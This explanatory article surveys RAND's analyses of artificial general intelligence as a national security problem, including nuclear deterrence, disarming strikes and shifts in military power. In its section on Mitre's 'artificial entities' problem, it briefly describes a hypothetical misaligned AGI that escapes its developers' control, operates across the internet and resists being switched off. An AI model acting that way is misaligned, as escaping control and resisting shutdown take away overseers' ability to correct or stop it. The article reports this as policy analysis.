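# RAND's analyses since 2023 of artificial general intelligence as a national security problem

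## RAND's work on AGI and the five problems it names

RAND is an American nonprofit research organisation that studies public policy. Since 2023 its researchers have published papers, mathematical models and reports on crisis games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They treat AGI as a national security problem, examining who would gain or lose power from it and whether the contest to build it could lead to war. A recurring worry in much of their work is that a state may expect its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AGI and consider using force while it still can. The United States and China, the two leading competitors, both have nuclear weapons, so that force could in principle extend to nuclear threats.

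### Origins

RAND began as a partnership between the Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It started studying distant technologies early. RAND's *Our History* begins with a report from May 1946, more than ten years before Sputnik, on how the United States could put a satellite into orbit. During the Cold War, RAND's best-known subject was nuclear war. According to the history magazine American Heritage, its analysts formed a close and self-assured circle, and their talk and memos produced a doctrine on nuclear weapons, deterrence and how to fight a nuclear war.

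In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter led a RAND team that studied where the United States should base its bombers. An enemy that can destroy bombers on the ground is tempted to strike first, because a successful surprise attack would also prevent retaliation. The team developed ways to make the bomber force more likely to survive. *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, credits the study with helping to turn American strategy towards a secure second strike, the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate. Strategists use the opposite term, a splendid first strike, for an attack that destroys or disables all of an enemy's means of retaliation. RAND's researchers now use this vocabulary to write about AGI.

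In November 2023, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) published *AI and Geopolitics*, an early RAND paper on how AI might affect the rise and fall of nations. They wrote four scenarios that differ in who controls the development of AI. In the first, lightly regulated American companies keep the lead. In the second, Washington nationalises the field on the model of the Manhattan Project. In the third, three Chinese organisations announce a breakthrough that surprises the world. In the fourth, governments, companies and universities build AI together in a consortium. Pavel, Ke and colleagues put the scenarios to technologists, policymakers and scholars. The consensus in 2023 was that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, though it might do better than the United States at building existing AI into its weapons and working practices.

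An early form of the later worry about force appears in two of the scenarios. After the American takeover, other governments start their own programmes because they fear being left behind. After the Chinese surprise, American leaders fear that China has gained an asymmetric military advantage. Pavel and colleagues did not extend either scenario to an attack. They discuss nuclear weapons only as history and in a comparison with nonproliferation, where they argue that AI lacks the chokepoints that make nuclear technology controllable. They also give AGI little space, treating it as a possible later development that governments could prepare for by practising on the AI they already have.

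RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative the following month. Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official who then headed RAND's division for global and emerging risks, and Joel Predd, a senior engineer, write in a newsletter essay, *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, that the initiative addresses the single question of how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They still presented the work as an initiative in a February 2026 webinar, *The Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd 2026). When Matan Chorev took over the division that March, RAND (2026) listed a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI among the division's parts. Predd directs the center, which reports having run hundreds of crisis simulations (RAND, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*).

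### What the terms mean

RAND's publications do not share one definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony given to a Senate subcommittee in March, defined it as human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". A few months later, the RAND newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) set a higher bar, defining AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of commissioned essays. Its editors asked for no particular definition, but noted afterwards that most contributors had in mind a system that does valuable tasks at or beyond the human level, across a general range, and with a degree of autonomy.

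A system that programs better than any human but fails at much other mental work might meet Mitre's definition but would not meet the newsletter's. Mitre's definition also includes superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, so a claim about "AGI" may refer to a system slightly better than a good engineer or to one far beyond any person. Mitre and Predd put little weight on the exact threshold, which they call potentially unknowable. Their case for preparation depends only on increasingly advanced AI transforming economies and armed forces.

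A first-mover advantage is the lasting benefit that a state gains, or believes a rival will gain, by reaching AGI first. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack responds to an enemy who seems about to strike. Bombing a rival's data centres for fear of what its AI could do in three years is preventive, and firing on a rival seen fuelling its missiles is preemptive. Writers on AGI often blur the two. Mitre, for instance, warns of "preemptive strategies" in a passage about racing and misjudged capabilities, but much of what he describes would count as preventive. A preventive attack rests on a forecast of the rival's future strength, and forecasts about AGI differ widely.

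### The five problems

Mitre and Predd published their list of "five hard national security problems" in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity on 25 March. He opened by asking what the US government would do if a leading AI lab announced that its next model could, on demand, do the work of one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of the profession. Programmers this skilled already exist, but not in such numbers. A top 1 percent of one million people would require a profession of 100 million, so no state could hire such a workforce. Mitre expected such a model to disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

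The first problem is the wonder weapon, a capability that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is software so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy cannot respond with a cyberattack of its own. The phrase resembles the language of nuclear strategy, but he does not claim that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. The lesser effects he names are an upset military balance in important regions, new risks of proliferation, and a faster technological race. Whether AGI could produce any such weapon is disputed.

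The second problem is systemic shifts, in which the balance of power changes because some states adopt AGI widely and well, not because of any single weapon. Mitre draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation for the view that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it. Widespread use of AGI could change the contest between forces that hide and forces that search for them, the trade-off between precise weapons and large numbers, or the choice between central and local command. Mitre does not draw the connection, but the first of these changes could also affect nuclear deterrence, since a secure second strike depends partly on submarines and mobile missiles that an enemy cannot find. His historical point also fits poorly with the wonder weapon problem. If adopting a technology usually matters more than inventing it first, a state that comes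 second has less to fear, and less reason for desperate measures, than a theory of decisive weapons would suggest.

The third problem is that AGI might act as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor", explaining to individuals and small groups without expertise the specific steps for creating virulent malware or a weapon of mass destruction. He concedes that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, but argues that the practical barriers are falling too, for example because agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, could do some of the work.

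The fourth problem is artificial entities, meaning AGIs that might have enough autonomy to count as global actors in their own right. Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its developers' control and operates across the internet. It could be misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its designers or operators did not intend. In the extreme case, its objectives would give it an incentive to resist being switched off. Pavel and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that AI could become a geopolitical actor as well as a factor in geopolitics.

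The last problem is instability on the way to AGI. As nations and companies race for dominance, tension rises, and the effort to get ahead may bring on the conflict it was supposed to deter. According to Mitre, what leaders believe about a rival's capabilities and intentions could matter as much as the technology, so a wonder weapon that nobody can build could still help to cause a war. Instability is the closest of the five problems to the use of force, but the testimony contains no scenario of a nuclear attack or nuclear threat over AGI. It uses the nuclear arms race and the Cold War as comparisons.

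### A rubric, and why there is no forecast

The authors do not predict when or whether AGI will arrive. When RAND asked Mitre for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, he said he did not know. He argued for planning anyway because AGI is plausible, its consequences would be profound, and a government that waits for certainty would be unprepared. He also saw technologists and security officials talking past each other. Technologists were raising alarms but lacked expertise in national security, while many security officials did not know where the technology might be going.

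The five problems therefore serve as a rubric, a checklist against which officials can hold a strategy. Mitre proposed that use to the senators for the National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon was then starting to write. The list is most useful where a policy that eases one problem makes another worse. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that this could happen unintentionally. His interview with RAND supplies two cases:

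- A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense to someone whose aim is to keep the United States in the lead. It might also spur China to race, which would aggravate instability.
- A moratorium on development until humans are certain they can control AGI deals with the rogue system. It also gives China or another country the chance to move ahead, and perhaps to turn the technology into a weapon.

Neither case proves that the policy is wrong. The first depends on how China would respond, and the second on whether other countries would join the moratorium or take advantage of it. The rubric does not weight the five problems, so an official can use it to see that a strategy neglects one of them, but not to decide how much instability to accept in return for a lead. A forecast would help with that choice, but the paper deliberately does not give one.

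RAND's researchers instead recommend preparations that make sense under many futures. Mitre (2025), in the video that accompanies his testimony, advised the government to learn the current state of a technology it does not develop, to let military operators experiment with the best models, and to write contingency plans for events such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, use recent history to support the case for contingency planning. They argue that before the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take.

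A year after the testimony, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) moved from listing problems to setting out two interdependent conditions for a good outcome. The first is an environment in which humans and AI can coexist and people keep meaningful agency. The second is a global security architecture that keeps relations among competing states stable enough to make building that environment possible. The first condition bears most directly on the problem of artificial entities, and the second on the problem of instability.

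Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the paper for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, highlighted its limited basis for cooperation between rivals: the United States and China both want to avoid a future that takes away their capacity for self-determination. This shared interest is real, but it can also work against peace, because a government that expects its rival's AGI to end its self-determination has a strong motive to stop that rival, by force if nothing else works.

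### Kinds of publication

RAND publishes this work in several forms, some of which represent the organisation's views more than others. Its research reports go through what RAND describes as a rigorous quality-assurance process. One of them, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers a series of Day After AGI exercises, in which players face an acute crisis caused by advanced AI and advise the government through a simulated National Security Advisor. Such a report gives evidence about how players reason in a given scenario, but it does not estimate how likely the scenario is.

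Expert Insights papers are shorter and more argumentative, and RAND describes the series as perspectives on timely policy issues. It includes the 2023 paper on the rise and fall of nations, the five-problems paper and *Finding Common Ground*. RAND does not count testimony as a research publication, although witnesses draw on its research. According to a footnote in Mitre's testimony, the opinions are his alone and do not represent those of RAND or the sponsors of its research. Articles in outside journals, such as Chorev and Predd's in *Foreign Affairs*, form another series. The newsletter is for hypotheses and early ideas, and Mitre and Predd call it a complement to the longer publications.

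Commissioned essays need the most careful attribution, because they too can appear under the Expert Insights label. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection by Kreps and colleagues and printed the essays largely as submitted. They include one by James Fearon that deals directly with nuclear weapons. The contributors contradict one another: Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more transparent race could make the world more stable, while Miles Brundage regards the speed of the race as a danger in itself. Quoting any of them as RAND's view would be a mistake. The same caution applies to the staff papers, since Mitre and Predd describe their initiative as "fueled by debate and disagreement".

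### Funding and its critics

RAND states that it initiated its AGI work independently and pays for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The named donors in 2025 were DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, two months before the AGI initiative began, for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy reports that Matheny gave the money from a later discretionary gift, worth $6 million, to the Technology and Security Policy Center, the RAND unit that then housed the initiative. Another $2.5 million followed in May 2025. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*,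 Matheny divided that sum among policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund.

In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz attacked these connections in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican. He claimed that RAND had played an outsized role in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had earlier given Congress. He also alleged that RAND had personal and financial ties to established AI companies that he believed stood to benefit from the order. His examples included an adjunct RAND scientist who had sat on OpenAI's board, and $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. Cruz demanded documents about the order's drafting and RAND's federal contracts. His letter was about regulation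 and online speech. He did not mention RAND's work on AGI and war or identify any research finding that a donor had changed.

RAND answers the general charge with a standing statement that its donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". It also names its funders and requires its staff to disclose conflicts of interest. The statement is RAND's own assurance, and it covers conclusions but not the choice of subject, which funding can affect without anyone changing what a paper says. Open Philanthropy made its $6 million gift under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and a funder with that concern has reason to pay for research that takes AGI seriously.

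## Whether AGI could give one state a decisive weapon

The first of the five problems that Mitre and Predd list is a wonder weapon. Such a weapon would have to let its owner force a rival to give up something vital, not just win battles, and leave the rival with no reply painful enough to make the attempt a mistake. Mitre gave the Senate the example of a cyberattack. RAND researchers have also imagined far better military planning, advanced autonomous weapons, and systems that make battlefield information untrustworthy. What any of these could achieve depends heavily on whether the target has nuclear weapons.

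### Four imagined weapons

Mitre's cyberattack would leave the victim unable to retaliate in cyberspace, but the victim would still have its missiles, ships and soldiers. To be decisive, the attack would also have to disable all the systems that command those forces at about the same time, and keep them disabled until the attacker had made a lasting gain. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, regards cyberspace as the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin. He also points out that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities.

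The fullest treatment of the subject is the political scientist James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Fearon takes seriously the danger that AGI could give one state an advantage in conventional war. A state that could clear every intruder out of its own networks while disabling its enemy's command and surveillance would greatly strengthen its armed forces, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had AGI, defences would improve too, and commanders who could not tell whether an enemy had penetrated their systems would have reason to hesitate before any complicated operation. Fearon thinks this doubt could make war slightly less likely.

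To be decisive, better planning would have to remove chance from war, and an intelligent enemy can reintroduce it. If a general chooses at random among four equally good routes, even a perfect planner has only a one-in-four chance of guessing the right one. Weisiger makes a related point about the German conquest of France in 1940. The plan succeeded, but if the French and British had understood it sooner and sent their forces towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Fearon argues that a government would also find it very hard to tell whether an AGI's forecasts were better than its own or badly misleading, because nobody has test data for a war that has not happened.

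Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine a country with sole possession of AGI sending out millions of autonomous combat drones, each as skilled as the German fighter ace Erich Hartmann. Such a force might overwhelm a weak neighbour, but to be decisive against a large, advanced state, it would have to win before the enemy adapted or the drones ran out. Weisiger doubts that it could. In Ukraine each innovation has prompted countermeasures, from targeted jamming to simple netting, and any system that gives one side an edge becomes the other side's preferred target. An AGI-run army would therefore depend on how fast its factories could replace its losses. Fearon expects improved targeting to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves.

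RAND's discussion of systems that corrupt information goes back at least to *Military Deception* (2019), a War on the Rocks commentary that RAND republished. It calls automated planners of deception "fog of war machines". Such a planner might add the telltale flaws of a deepfake to its own side's genuine radio traffic, so that an enemy could no longer learn to tell real signals from false ones. Expensive sensors would keep collecting data that neither analysts nor AI could interpret.

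A fog of war machine would be decisive in an attack only if the victim stayed confused long enough to withhold or waste its fire, while the attacker still understood the situation accurately. Its more obvious use is concealment, and a state that fears for its missiles could use it to hide them. It is therefore the only wonder weapon on the list that would probably make a disarming strike harder.

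### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon's chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a small country facing a great power needed a strong ally. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not noticeably improved its ability to make North Korea stop building its own.

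The same reasoning applies to a rival made rich by AGI. It could buy tanks and drones, but it would still be dangerous to march on the capital of a state that can destroy some of the invader's cities. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the stakes can outbid a stronger opponent.

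An AGI race that works like an auction can still go badly wrong, and it leaves states much to fight over. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. A state with AGI might win a series of proxy wars without attacking its nuclear rivals' own territory. They think that if the United States lost the race, it would be unable to police the globe but could still defend itself, provided that nuclear deterrence survived.

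So AGI would have to undo deterrence, and Fearon sees two ways it might do this, through a disarming strike or through a near-perfect defence against whatever the enemy launched. He uses "AGI" broadly, for everything from current AI to superintelligence, so that nobody can avoid his argument by redefining the term. But he insists on some limits to the powers people assume AGI has. If it could do anything physics allows, no defence would be conceivable, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing to build it would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with the result. He calls arguing from such unlimited powers "Calvinball", after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go.

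### Attacking the command system

An AGI might break into the network leaders use to order a nuclear launch, then disable it or take it over. Fearon proposes a rigorous air gap, meaning that the critical computers have no connection to outside networks. Nuclear systems already have air gaps to a significant degree. Some links must still carry messages, including radio or acoustic signals to submarines and some mobile launchers. For these he suggests strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. There is little to hack in the weapons themselves. Goldstein and Salib observe that the first bombs contained no computing equipment, though they allow that an advanced AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

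Weisiger says that AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a reason for caution about this claim, because it is widely thought to have reached isolated machines on removable drives. Intrusion across an air gap is possible, but it is slow and uncertain, which is a serious obstacle to an attack that must work everywhere on the same day.

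The effects of a successful intrusion would also have to last. In Fearon's view, the loss of command and communications would be temporary, so the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. Sabotaging the missiles or submarines might disable them for longer, since the victim would have to repair or replace them.

Tests of AI models' hacking skills address only part of this problem. Testers typically set a model to work on a simulated network and measure how far it gets. A high score is a good reason to expect more and faster intrusions into ordinary networks. It is weak evidence that the model could enter an isolated command system whose design it has never seen, reach every part of it undetected, and keep the weapons out of use until missiles arrived. A developer's decision to place a model in its highest category of cyber risk is also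 weak evidence of this. The model could deserve that rating for the harm it might do to companies and power grids, and the rating would not help an attacker locate the enemy's submarines.

Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or extort the officers who run the command system, or the country's leaders. He adds that in such a world nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems. This is his least satisfying reply, because blackmail, unlike brainwashing, is an ordinary tool of espionage. But an attacker would have to coerce or control enough people to block every route to retaliation, and one person who refused and reported the approach could expose the plan.

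### Stopping the missiles

A perfect missile defence would make an enemy's warheads useless without destroying any of them on the ground. Fearon thinks it faces even worse obstacles than a first strike does. The shield would have thousands of hardware, software and human points of failure, and its owner could not test it at full scale. The enemy could use hypersonic missiles and fractional orbital bombardment systems, which send a warhead part of the way around the earth before bringing it down. Both can change course unpredictably. The enemy could also add more of them, along with cheap decoys, and soon give the defence more objects than it could track and identify. If the enemy feared that AGI would hijack its missiles' communications, it could program them in isolation and launch them without further contact, though Fearon concedes that this would be dangerous.

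Even a perfect missile defence would stop only weapons that arrive by air. Smugglers move huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and Fearon asks why a desperate state could not move small nuclear devices the same way. It could also release uncrewed undersea vehicles near a port. Before one attack on Russian airfields, Ukraine hid the drones deep inside Russia. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a fast nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself over long distances, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon is sceptical ("That would really be something") of the suggestion that AGI would detect every smuggled bomb.

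### Finding what the enemy has hidden

A disarming strike would also require locating all of an adversary's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, as Nikita Lalwani explains in an interview with Rodriguez. AGI might make these concealed weapons easier to find. Iskander Rehman, who did his research as a political scientist at RAND, writes in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that a superintelligence combining data from many sensors could perhaps detect a submarine from its wake or from tiny changes in water temperature. It could also locate missiles on trucks and trains much faster than analysts can today.

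The side hiding its weapons could respond in many ways. Fearon mentions keeping bombers in the air and burying spare weapons that crews could load later. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy ship could hunt them. Rehman suggests fleets of underwater drones that adjust their signatures to resemble a missile submarine's. Simpler decoys are common in Ukraine, where both armies deploy dummies that imitate the look, radar return and heat of real equipment. He expects the advantage to shift back and forth between hiders and finders, with each lead short-lived and hard to measure while it lasts.

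A state hiding its nuclear forces has one lasting advantage. It knows the weaknesses of its own submarines and launchers better than any enemy does, as Lin (2025) points out in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of a book by RAND's Edward Geist. It can simulate an attack on them and test countermeasures, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet. Lin finds it absurd to assume that a nuclear power would watch passively while its forces became visible. Air forces responded to radar with jamming, reflective chaff and low flying, and missile forces responded to missile defences with multiple warheads and devices to help them get through.

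### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose that an enemy has 100 warheads, and that an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If an attack had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, at least one would survive 63 percent of the time. Exactly one would survive 37 percent of the time, and two or more would survive 26 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one. With 300 warheads and a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy them all only 5 percent of the time.

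These figures are hypothetical, and they assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', which isn't true of real forces. Warheads on the same submarine, for example, survive or are destroyed together. If the 100 warheads were split evenly among five submarines, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, the chance of complete success would rise to 95 percent, but any failure would leave at least 20 warheads. In the extreme case, where a single cause determines the fate of all 100, the attacker would destroy all of them 99 percent of the time and none the other 1 percent. The average number of survivors is one in all three cases, but correlation makes complete success more likely and leaves many more warheads when the attack fails.

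Both sides can affect how correlated the attacker's misses are. A defender that spreads its warheads across submarines, trucks and bombers forces the attacker to succeed in several different ways at once. If the attacker's software has a wrong model of how the defender uses decoys, the error will spoil many shots at the same time. An attacker that treated its misses as independent would then have badly underestimated the chance of a disaster.

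Fearon's objection is more basic, because he doubts that anyone could know what these numbers should be. A disarming strike depends on many thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles, software and people. A national air traffic system is also complicated, but its operators can learn from its failures because it runs every day, whereas a first strike happens only once. Even if AGI improved every component, it might still be unable to give a leader a trustworthy estimate of whether the whole strike would work.

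A strike might still succeed, but whoever ordered it would be relying on a simulation and would risk losing cities if it was wrong. Fearon guesses that few leaders would see enough to gain from taking that risk. He does not rule out that a reckless leader would take it, and a leader who wrongly trusted the simulation would be dangerous too.

### What superintelligence could not compute

Fearon takes part of his case from Geist's work. Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), the book that Lin reviewed, argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe. It disputes an old military hope of being able to find and target everything. Lin recounts that in 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that within the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the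 earth. That period has ended, and armies in Ukraine still mistake decoys for real targets.

Geist gives two reasons why more sensors and bigger computers will not provide this complete view. One is that data can be wrong, since a report may come from an enemy agent or a faulty instrument. Deciding which reports to distrust requires a theory about the sources, and data alone cannot supply that theory because any data used to check the reports may also be unreliable.

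His other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A computer that fuses data from many sensors has to work out which state of the world would explain all the data. If it must decide whether each of 30 contacts is a launcher or a decoy before the launchers move, and each decision affects the others, there are about a billion combinations. With 60 contacts there are about a billion billion. Good methods skip most of the combinations, but for a large class of such problems computer scientists know of no method that stays fast in the worst case, and most of them doubt that one exists. Extra data rule out some wrong answers but also add to the work of finding the right one.

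According to Fearon, Geist concludes from this that AGI certainly could not solve the sensor problems that stand in the way of a splendid first strike. Lin admires the book but identifies two ways around the difficulty. The theory describes the worst case, and a commander may face only easier ones. A computer can also approximate the answer, which often takes far less computation, although the quality of the approximation depends on assumptions that may prove false.

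These exceptions help a commander in a conventional battle more than one planning to disarm a nuclear power, because finding most of an enemy's tanks can be enough, while finding most of its missile submarines is not. The enemy also adds decoys to make the problem as hard as possible. Even so, complexity theory cannot establish whether a particular navy's decoys would deceive a particular set of sensors, and the answer may differ from one country to another.

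Geist returned to the subject with Alvin Moon in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND working paper whose subtitle calls it a preliminary framework. According to Fearon, it discusses the constraints that computational complexity and the laws of physics would place on AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists similar constraints on superintelligence: signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. It adds that every measurement has finite precision, which limits how well anyone can predict or control a complicated system.

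These limits are not equally useful to a defender. The speed of light would not protect a submarine, since a signal can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. Poor observation and complexity are much more relevant to the problem an attacker would face. RAND researchers have also applied the idea of limits to containing AI itself. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent*, introduced in a newsletter post, offers the hypothesis that scientific and engineering constraints could support reliable safeguards, without claiming that a perfect defence is possible.

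### The case that deterrence could fail

Several writers think new technology could expose hidden nuclear forces to attack. Goldstein and Salib cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few commentators on AGI to address the question directly, who claims that superintelligent AI could locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Others share this worry without assuming superintelligence. Lin cites Rose Gottemoeller's concern that widespread sensors and large-scale data analysis are making retaliatory forces vulnerable, and James Johnson's view that AI could make it faster and cheaper to hunt for mobile missiles.

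If Aschenbrenner is right, the first nuclear power to build AGI might soon be the only nuclear power, able to demand tribute or annex territory. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether he is. They note that submarines are small, the ocean is vast, and physics limits how much usable engine noise travels through churning seawater. They also warn against both underrating what AI could transform and assuming that nothing would be too difficult for it.

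Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly each side could act. Nearly all of Fearon's answers are measures a threatened state could take, such as new decoys, stricter air gaps and different ways of delivering a bomb. Some would take years to build. If AGI gave its owner a working method of finding submarines before the rival knew it existed, the rival would face the attack with the forces it already had. In discussing conventional missile forces, Fearon acknowledges that time lags and speed of implementation could matter, and the point seems to apply to nuclear forces as well. But an attacker would also need time to build the sensors and drones, and a programme on the scale Aschenbrenner imagines would be hard to hide.

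The argument is also weaker for some states than for others. Fearon's conclusion concerns countries that have taken care to make their nuclear forces survivable. An attacker has to get fewer things right to destroy a small arsenal with few hiding places. Rehman asks what would happen if South Korea, which already plans to strike the North's forces with conventional weapons, acquired far better tracking and targeting systems. North Korea is Fearon's favourite example of a weak state that nuclear weapons protect, but it may be among the first to have that protection tested.

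Fearon still concludes that a sudden wonder weapon is not likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or an attack on a rival's AGI programme. He would pay more attention to the danger that individuals and small groups will use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons.

### The price of staying hidden

Fearon concedes that AGI could weaken a state's ability to retaliate with its current forces, even if it could never remove that ability. The state would respond by building more weapons or changing how it deploys them, and these efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive. Even then, he thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, and he worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

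Some of the responses would make a nuclear arsenal harder to neutralise but raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country afraid of losing its president to an AGI-guided assassination might let more people order a launch. It might also adopt a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. A weaker state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, a threat that needs no missiles and that missile defence could not stop.

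There are precedents for making nuclear launch more automatic. According to Rehman, Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system designed to pass launch authority down if a nuclear strike cut off the leadership. North Korea stated in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Horowitz (2026) tentatively suggests that the more confidence nuclear states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they appear to be to use AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

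Deception also carries risks. Rehman expects that chronic uncertainty about who could destroy what would encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying, although it might also discourage a first strike, since an attacker unsure of its targets has reason to wait. A flood of false data could interfere with the AI systems that help run nuclear forces, including the safeguards meant to keep those systems under control. The safest countermeasures are probably those that protect weapons without letting more people or a machine decide when to fire, and a submarine in Lake Superior does this much better than a bomb smuggled into a foreign city.

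## Whether a shift in power would be sudden or gradual

A state could lose ground to a rival that makes better use of AGI, even if the rival has no wonder weapon. Mitre and Predd call this the problem of systemic shifts. The danger depends a good deal on how fast the shift happens, and RAND's researchers disagree about the speed. Some expect many uneven steps that give each side time to adjust. But in an economic model that RAND published in 2026, a head start of a few months could, under certain conditions, grow until the other side could not catch up.

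### Adopting a technology and inventing it

Michael Horowitz, whose history Mitre relies on here, explains in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why new ways of fighting spread to some states and not others. He emphasises how much money an innovation requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it well. Established powers tend to gain from innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits. They can fall behind when an innovation requires new careers, new training and a new idea of what a service is for, because they have the most invested in the old ways. Britain's navy, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies went further in building fleets around it.

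Adopting AI seems to require both money and organizational change. Only a few companies and states can afford to train the most advanced models, but an army that buys access to one still has to change how it plans, trains and promotes people. OpenAI similarly argues, in a paper on international security, that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. AGI could be an exception if it did much of the work of adoption itself, by rewriting old software or redesigning a supply system, though generals and legislators would still have to agree to the changes.

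In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine where such changes might matter most in war. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They tentatively conclude that the US military should look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Under mission command, a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

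ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* recounts the report's example of mass. One side has 300 superb autonomous fighter jets, each able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost. The other has 950 cheap drones, and the drones win. The result fits Lanchester's square law, a formula from the time of the First World War for battles in which every aircraft can fire at any enemy. It measures a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of their number:

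Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

If the aircraft could fight only one-on-one, each side's strength would rise in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square. The jets would then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950 and would win easily. The case for mass therefore depends on cheap drones coordinating well enough to concentrate their fire, which AI might make possible.

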